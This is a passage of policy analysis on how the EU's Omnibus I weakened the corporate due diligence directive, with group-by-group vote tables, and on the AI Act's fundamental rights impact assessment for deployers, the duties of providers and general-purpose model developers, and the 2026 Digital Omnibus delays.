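The Commission proposed Omnibus I in February 2025. In April the EU postponed the directive by a year to allow time for negotiations, and in June the national governments agreed on their position. In the Parliament, the EPP first negotiated a compromise with the centre-left, the liberals and the Greens, which already contained the threshold of 5,000 employees, according to Insurance Journal's *EU Lawmakers Agree to Drastically Curtail ESG Directives* (2025). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says the EPP forced the compromise by threatening to side with the far right instead.

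On 22 October 2025 the full Parliament rejected this negotiating mandate by 318 votes to 309, with 34 abstentions (European Parliament, *MEPs to vote on simplified sustainability and due diligence rules in November*, 2025). The ballot was secret, according to Morrison Foerster's *EU Sustainability Developments Unpacked* (2025), so there is no record of which groups defeated the mandate.

The EPP then sought support from the groups on its right. The Parliament adopted a new mandate on 13 November by 382 votes to 249, with 13 abstentions, and approved the final deal with the governments on 16 December by 428 to 218, with 17 abstentions. The table gives each group's votes for, against and abstaining, from HowTheyVote.eu's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements* for November and its *Corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements* for December.

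| Group | 13 November | 16 December |
|---|---|---|
| The Left | 0 / 40 / 0 | 0 / 42 / 0 |
| Greens/EFA | 0 / 47 / 0 | 0 / 49 / 0 |
| S&D | 15 / 109 / 0 | 14 / 112 / 0 |
| Renew Europe | 17 / 46 / 1 | 56 / 4 / 6 |
| EPP | 172 / 1 / 1 | 175 / 3 / 0 |
| ECR | 71 / 0 / 0 | 73 / 1 / 0 |
| Patriots for Europe | 76 / 0 / 0 | 77 / 0 / 0 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 23 / 0 / 0 | 23 / 0 / 0 |
| Non-attached | 8 / 6 / 11 | 10 / 7 / 11 |

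Renew was the only group to change sides between the two votes, and the deal would have passed without it. In November, the EPP needed the groups to its right to win. In December, with Renew's support, the EPP would have won by 255 votes to 217 even if those groups had all abstained. Patriots for Europe member Kinga Gál said the credit for the November result "clearly belongs to the Patriots", as The European Conservative's *EPP Votes With Right To Ease Corporate Sustainability Rules* reported.

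The roll calls are a rough guide to what each group thinks of due diligence, because the deal members voted on also cut sustainability reporting. A motion to reject the deal outright failed by 117 votes to 540, according to HowTheyVote.eu, so at least 101 of the members who voted against the deal did not support the motion to reject it.

### Competitiveness, cost and trade pressure

Business groups argued for months that the directive would damage European competitiveness. Their best-known support came from Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, who called the EU's due diligence framework "a major source of regulatory burden" in his 2024 report on competitiveness. The EPP's Jörgen Warborn, who led the Parliament's work on the file, said the November vote would simplify rules and cut costs (Singsit, 2025, *EU backs plan for watered down corporate sustainability reporting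 rules*).

Omnibus I repeats Draghi's phrase in its preamble but gives no figure for what due diligence costs or how much the higher thresholds would save. No company had yet had to comply with the directive when Draghi wrote, so the burden he described was a forecast. The forecast had some basis, because the German act already required similar work, but it is a weak reason for removing most of the companies. It is weaker still for AI developers, whose main upstream risks may lie with a limited number of labelling and hardware suppliers.

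The NGOs' reply is that the choice between competitiveness and human rights is a false one. They can point to more than 200 companies and investors, among them Allianz, H&M and Nestlé, that urged the EU not to weaken its sustainability rules. These are large companies, some of which had presumably already paid for due diligence and did not want competitors to avoid it, but that is itself evidence that they found the cost bearable. The fear that Europe would be regulating alone has also weakened. Britain now plans to make human rights due diligence mandatory, according to Andrea A. (2026), in *The UK plans to strengthen corporate accountability. Is the EU falling behind?*

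Pressure also came from the United States. According to García Esteban's *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed* (2026), the EU undertook in the Turnberry deal, the 2025 trade agreement, to ensure that the directive does not unduly restrict transatlantic trade. Exporters of liquefied natural gas were among the loudest critics, according to S&P Global's *European Parliament votes to lighten sustainability, due diligence regulations* (2025). American AI developers as large as Microsoft or Google gained little from the higher thresholds, and they could reasonably complain that a European rival with few employees is not covered. The rival could answer that the directive counts its worldwide sales but only their sales in the EU.

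García Esteban notes that new Chinese rules restrict the supply chain information that the directive requires, so a developer that buys hardware from China could be unable to obey both.

In its July 2031 report, the Commission must also address whether to return to the earlier thresholds of 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, and whether to cover companies in high-risk sectors, though the directive does not say which sectors those are. The Commission will have little experience to draw on, because the directive will have applied for only two years and companies that use the calendar year have until the end of 2031 to publish their first statements.

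## The AI Act's impact assessment for deployers and its duties on developers

The AI Act regulates much of what the due diligence directive leaves out, because it applies to the banks, employers and police forces that use AI systems. But only certain users must carry out the Act's one assessment devoted to fundamental rights, under Article 27. Developers have other duties, which almost entirely concern the product rather than the customer.

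### Who must assess under Article 27

Article 27 requires public bodies and private providers of public services, such as private schools or hospitals, to carry out an impact assessment if they use a system that is high-risk because its use appears in Annex III. This is the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring, welfare, policing and migration. Critical infrastructure is also on the list, but Article 27 exempts it. Other companies have to carry out an assessment only if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

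A bank that scores loan applicants must therefore carry out an Article 27 assessment. A supermarket chain that uses AI to sort job applications normally need not, although hiring is also a high-risk use. The supermarket must still assign competent staff to oversee the tool, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants about it. It probably also owes a data protection impact assessment. A private hospital with the same hiring tool apparently must carry out the Article 27 assessment. Under the article's wording, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, the duty depends on who the user is, and the tool need not be part of the public service.

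This distinction is hard to justify by the severity of the harm, since losing a job because of a biased program can hurt someone as much as losing a loan. The due diligence directive has nearly the opposite gap, because its Annex prohibits unequal treatment in employment but not in lending.

### What the bank has to do

Before it first uses the model, the bank must set out six things:

1. the process in which it will use the model, in line with the purpose the provider intended;
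2. for how long and how often it will use it;
3. which groups of people the model is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking into account what the provider has disclosed;
5. how staff will oversee the model, following the provider's instructions;
6. what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaints procedure.

The bank then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, using a template from the Commission's AI Office. It may start using the model without the authority's approval. If one of the six elements later changes, the bank must update the information.

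The sixth element concerns what happens after something goes wrong. If a bank finds that its model will wrongly refuse many recent immigrants, it can describe a complaints procedure and use the model anyway without breaching Article 27, though equality or data protection law might still stop it. The Act also sets no EU-wide maximum fine for violating Article 27, so each country decides how to punish a bank that skips the assessment.

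### What the Parliament asked for in 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no such assessment, and neither did the Council's position of December 2022. The Parliament added one in June 2023 that was much stricter than the version in the final Act. It covered every deployer of a high-risk system outside critical infrastructure, so it would have included the supermarket. Deployers would have had to produce a detailed plan for reducing the harm they identified, and could not have used the system without one. Deployers other than small and medium-sized companies would also have had to seek the views of people likely to be affected, through equality bodies and similar representatives, and give those bodies six weeks to reply.

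National governments resisted a general duty on private companies. The December 2023 deal limited the assessment to the public sector and public services, plus credit and insurance. It kept the description of affected groups and the notice to the authority, but dropped the duty to refrain from deployment and the six-week consultation. Most public bodies must still enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, but private banks do not have to publish anything.

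### What providers owe

The AI Act places fundamental rights duties on providers as well as deployers. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. For a credit model, this would include testing whether it wrongly rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often than those from another.

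Article 9, however, covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by giving users adequate technical information. If a provider learns that a customer has a record of abuse, it can't fix that problem through design, and Article 9 does not require it to refuse the sale.

Under Article 13, the provider must give deployers instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks, and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The bank depends on these instructions for the fourth element of its assessment. After the sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights.

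General-purpose models complicate this division of labour. If a bank turns a general chatbot into a credit scorer, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the duties in Article 9 as well as Article 27. The chatbot's developer must then help the bank with documentation and technical access, unless it "has clearly specified", which a sentence in the terms of use can do, that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that openly supplies its model for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and access it will provide.

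### Article 55 and the 2025 Code of Practice

The developers of the most capable general-purpose models have additional duties under Article 55. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must test their models (including by attacking them), assess and reduce "systemic risks" at EU level, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

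In July 2025, experts appointed by the Commission completed a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to demonstrate compliance. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider a wider group of subjects, including fundamental rights, discrimination and privacy, when they look for further systemic risks. If a company considers discrimination and concludes that it isn't a systemic risk of its model, the Code requires nothing more on that subject.

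The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, an NGO, objected to earlier drafts of the Code that made assessing such risks optional. So did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including the Socialist Brando Benifei. Meta refused to sign the final Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but Article 55 still binds the company.

The Code's drafters have a decent defence in the definition of systemic risk, which requires a risk to be "specific" to the most advanced capabilities. Discrimination does not obviously meet that test, because a simple CV-sorting program can discriminate too. But the definition also expressly names fundamental rights, and a small bias in a model on which thousands of companies build would spread at the kind of scale the Act is meant to address. A developer should at least have to measure such a bias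 before deciding that it is not systemic.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

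### How the duties fall short of the UN standard

Unlike the UN standard, the AI Act does not cover, for instance, the working conditions of the people who label training data. Under the Act, a developer must examine what its system can do, but need not examine who is buying it or use its leverage over a customer who abuses it. The buyer's record of union busting in the OECD's example would matter under the Act only if it pointed to a risk that the developer could reduce by redesigning the system or explaining it better.

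The other large gap is in remedies. Someone harmed by a high-risk system can complain to the market surveillance authority and, in many cases, ask the deployer to explain a decision, but neither step brings compensation. The Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly cover software, but they compensate only for injury, damaged property and lost data. Someone rejected by a hiring tool because of her ethnicity would have to bring a claim under equality or data protection law, usually against the employer.

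The Act also allows companies to export systems that it bans in the EU. For example, it prohibits most systems that infer employees' emotions at work, but a company in the EU may still build one and sell it to an employer outside the EU, provided nobody uses the output in the EU. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position by the digital rights network EDRi, Amnesty International and others, describes such companies as "profiting from human rights violations abroad". In 2023 the Parliament wanted the bans to cover EU companies selling such systems abroad, but the final text left this out. NGOs hoped that the due diligence directive would fill the AI Act's gaps, but its limits on downstream activities make that unlikely for these exports.

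A reasonable legal argument for leaving exports out is that the AI Act rests on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, and another country may permit what the EU prohibits. But the EU could use its separate powers over trade to ban exports of the worst of the prohibited AI systems, as it already does for equipment that has no practical use other than torture or execution.

The export gap also covers high-risk systems that are legal in the EU. Even if the Act's high-risk rules had been in force when the German company Cognitec supplied the Home Office, they would not have governed that sale, because Britain is outside the EU. Britain would have benefited only indirectly, if Cognitec had also sold the same version in the EU and tested it for sale there.

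### Should deployers or developers do the assessment?

Deployers know things about how a system is used that its developer can't. The same credit score may lead one bank to refuse a loan automatically and another to call the applicant for an interview. Only the bank knows how it uses the score, who its applicants are and whether its staff have time to question a score. The developer of a general-purpose model knows even less about what each customer is doing, and an assessment of every possible use would probably be long and vague.

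Developers control the design and the data, so if they correct a fault, every customer can benefit. A town's welfare office may have nobody who could find a flaw in a complex model, and if a hundred towns each tried, they would duplicate one another's work. A deployer also has to take the provider's disclosures largely on trust. If the instructions omit the error rate for older women, the deployer may not know to ask about it.

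Choudhury's arrest suggests that neither duties on developers nor impact assessments by deployers are enough alone. Better testing by the developer would not by itself have helped, because newer versions of the algorithm already existed and police forces had lobbied for the more biased option. An Article 27 assessment would have made a police force write down the risk to Black and Asian people, but the force that wanted the biased setting would have written the assessment itself, and no one would have had to approve it.

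Providers can also affect whether a deployer must carry out an impact assessment. Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that its system, though intended for a listed use, poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. The deployer then has no duty under Article 27. This exemption is not available for the bank's credit model, because listed systems that profile people always count as high-risk, but it could apply to a tool that prepares files for a welfare office.

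Article 27(2) allows a deployer, in similar cases, to rely on an earlier assessment of its own or on "existing impact assessments carried out by provider". Relying on the provider's assessment could work well for the fourth element, the risks of harm, because the provider has the test results, but it works badly for the first two, which describe the deployer's own procedures. The Act does not require providers to produce a fundamental rights impact assessment for their customers. A provider that does so has a commercial interest in making the risks look manageable, and many banks could end up relying on the same optimistic assessment.

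A sensible division of duties would require the developer to assess how the system's design affects people's rights and the deployer to assess how its own procedures affect them. Articles 9 and 27 come fairly close to this division for credit scoring. In private hiring, the deployer has no such duty. Nobody in any sector has to examine whether the developer should supply a particular customer at all, a question only the developer can act on before the sale.

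### The Digital Omnibus on AI

Deployers have not yet had to carry out these assessments. The rules for uses listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. The final amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

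The delay may last much longer for some systems. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026), from an NGO that specialises in civil society law, warns that developers could rush systems to market before the deadline, because older systems are exempt until someone substantially modifies them. The exemption applies to "operators", which includes deployers, so a bank already using a credit model by December 2027 may never have to assess it under Article 27 if the design stays the same. Providers and public-sector deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

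Other changes affect how well the assessments will work. The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems they had exempted under Article 6(3). The Parliament and the Council kept the requirement, but the public entry no longer has to give the reasons for the exemption or the countries where the system is on sale. The amendments also weakened the duty to ensure that staff understand AI. ECNL fears this will lower the quality of the assessments.

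### Does Article 27 duplicate data protection assessments?

Some industry groups asked for the removal of Article 27, according to ECNL. The usual complaint is that it duplicates data protection law, which already requires an assessment when processing personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's "rights and freedoms", a phrase that covers more than privacy. A bank would describe its credit model, the people it affects, the risks and the safeguards in that assessment, and then do much the same for another authority.

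EDRi accepts that a good data protection assessment should consider all fundamental rights, but replies that in practice most organisations concentrate on data security. It adds that some harm comes from automation itself or from data that isn't personal. For example, a welfare office may protect its files perfectly and still leave claimants with no one who can reconsider a wrong decision.

The two assessments do overlap for the bank, whose model runs almost entirely on personal data, but that is a reason to let the bank reuse its work, which the final text does. The original Article 27(4), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, said only that the new assessment "shall complement" the data protection assessment. Deployers may now cite or copy the relevant parts of the data protection assessment if those parts already meet a requirement of Article 27. ECNL had itself recommended cross-references.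 EDRi does not object in principle, but worries that deployers will claim the data protection assessment covers everything.

The savings from going further would probably be modest. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that the Commission estimated its proposed amendments to the AI Act would save up to €429.5 million a year. Almost all of that would come from looser rules on staff knowledge of AI, the delay, and lighter rules for medium-sized companies, none of which concerns the content of Article 27.

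### How the Parliament voted in 2026

On 26 March 2026 the Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Outdoor Group's *European Parliament adopts its position on AI Omnibus*. It approved the final deal on 16 June by a smaller majority, 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* breaks down the June vote by political group.

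| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Greens/EFA | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| S&D | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew Europe | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| EPP | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| ECR | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots for Europe | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Non-attached | 9 | 14 | 5 |

The coalition was quite different from the one behind Omnibus I. The EPP won with the centre-left, the liberals and most of the Greens, while most members to its right abstained. The ECR, Renew, the Patriots and Europe of Sovereign Nations all said the deal did not simplify the rules enough, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Patriots' motion to reject the deal failed by 135 votes to 468. EDRi had also urged members to reject the deal because it weakened the Act.

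The Greens and The Left both thought the Act had not needed reopening, yet most Greens voted for the deal. Both groups welcomed the deal's ban on "nudification" tools, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. The vote is therefore weak evidence of what members thought of Article 27. National loyalties also mattered. Of the 73 French members who voted, 57 abstained.

### The AI Office's template

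The AI Office published a draft template for Article 27 on 16 November 2026, with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The office is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 and recruiting deployers to test the draft on their own systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The template's questions follow the six elements, and deployers will have to use the final version. An accompanying notice explains, among other things, how the assessment relates to the provider's obligations.

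The template could settle much of the argument about duplication. If it requires a specific answer on each affected group and each risk, a general reference to a data protection assessment will not be enough. It could also require a deployer that relies on a provider's assessment to explain why its own case is similar, making it harder for many banks to submit the same document.
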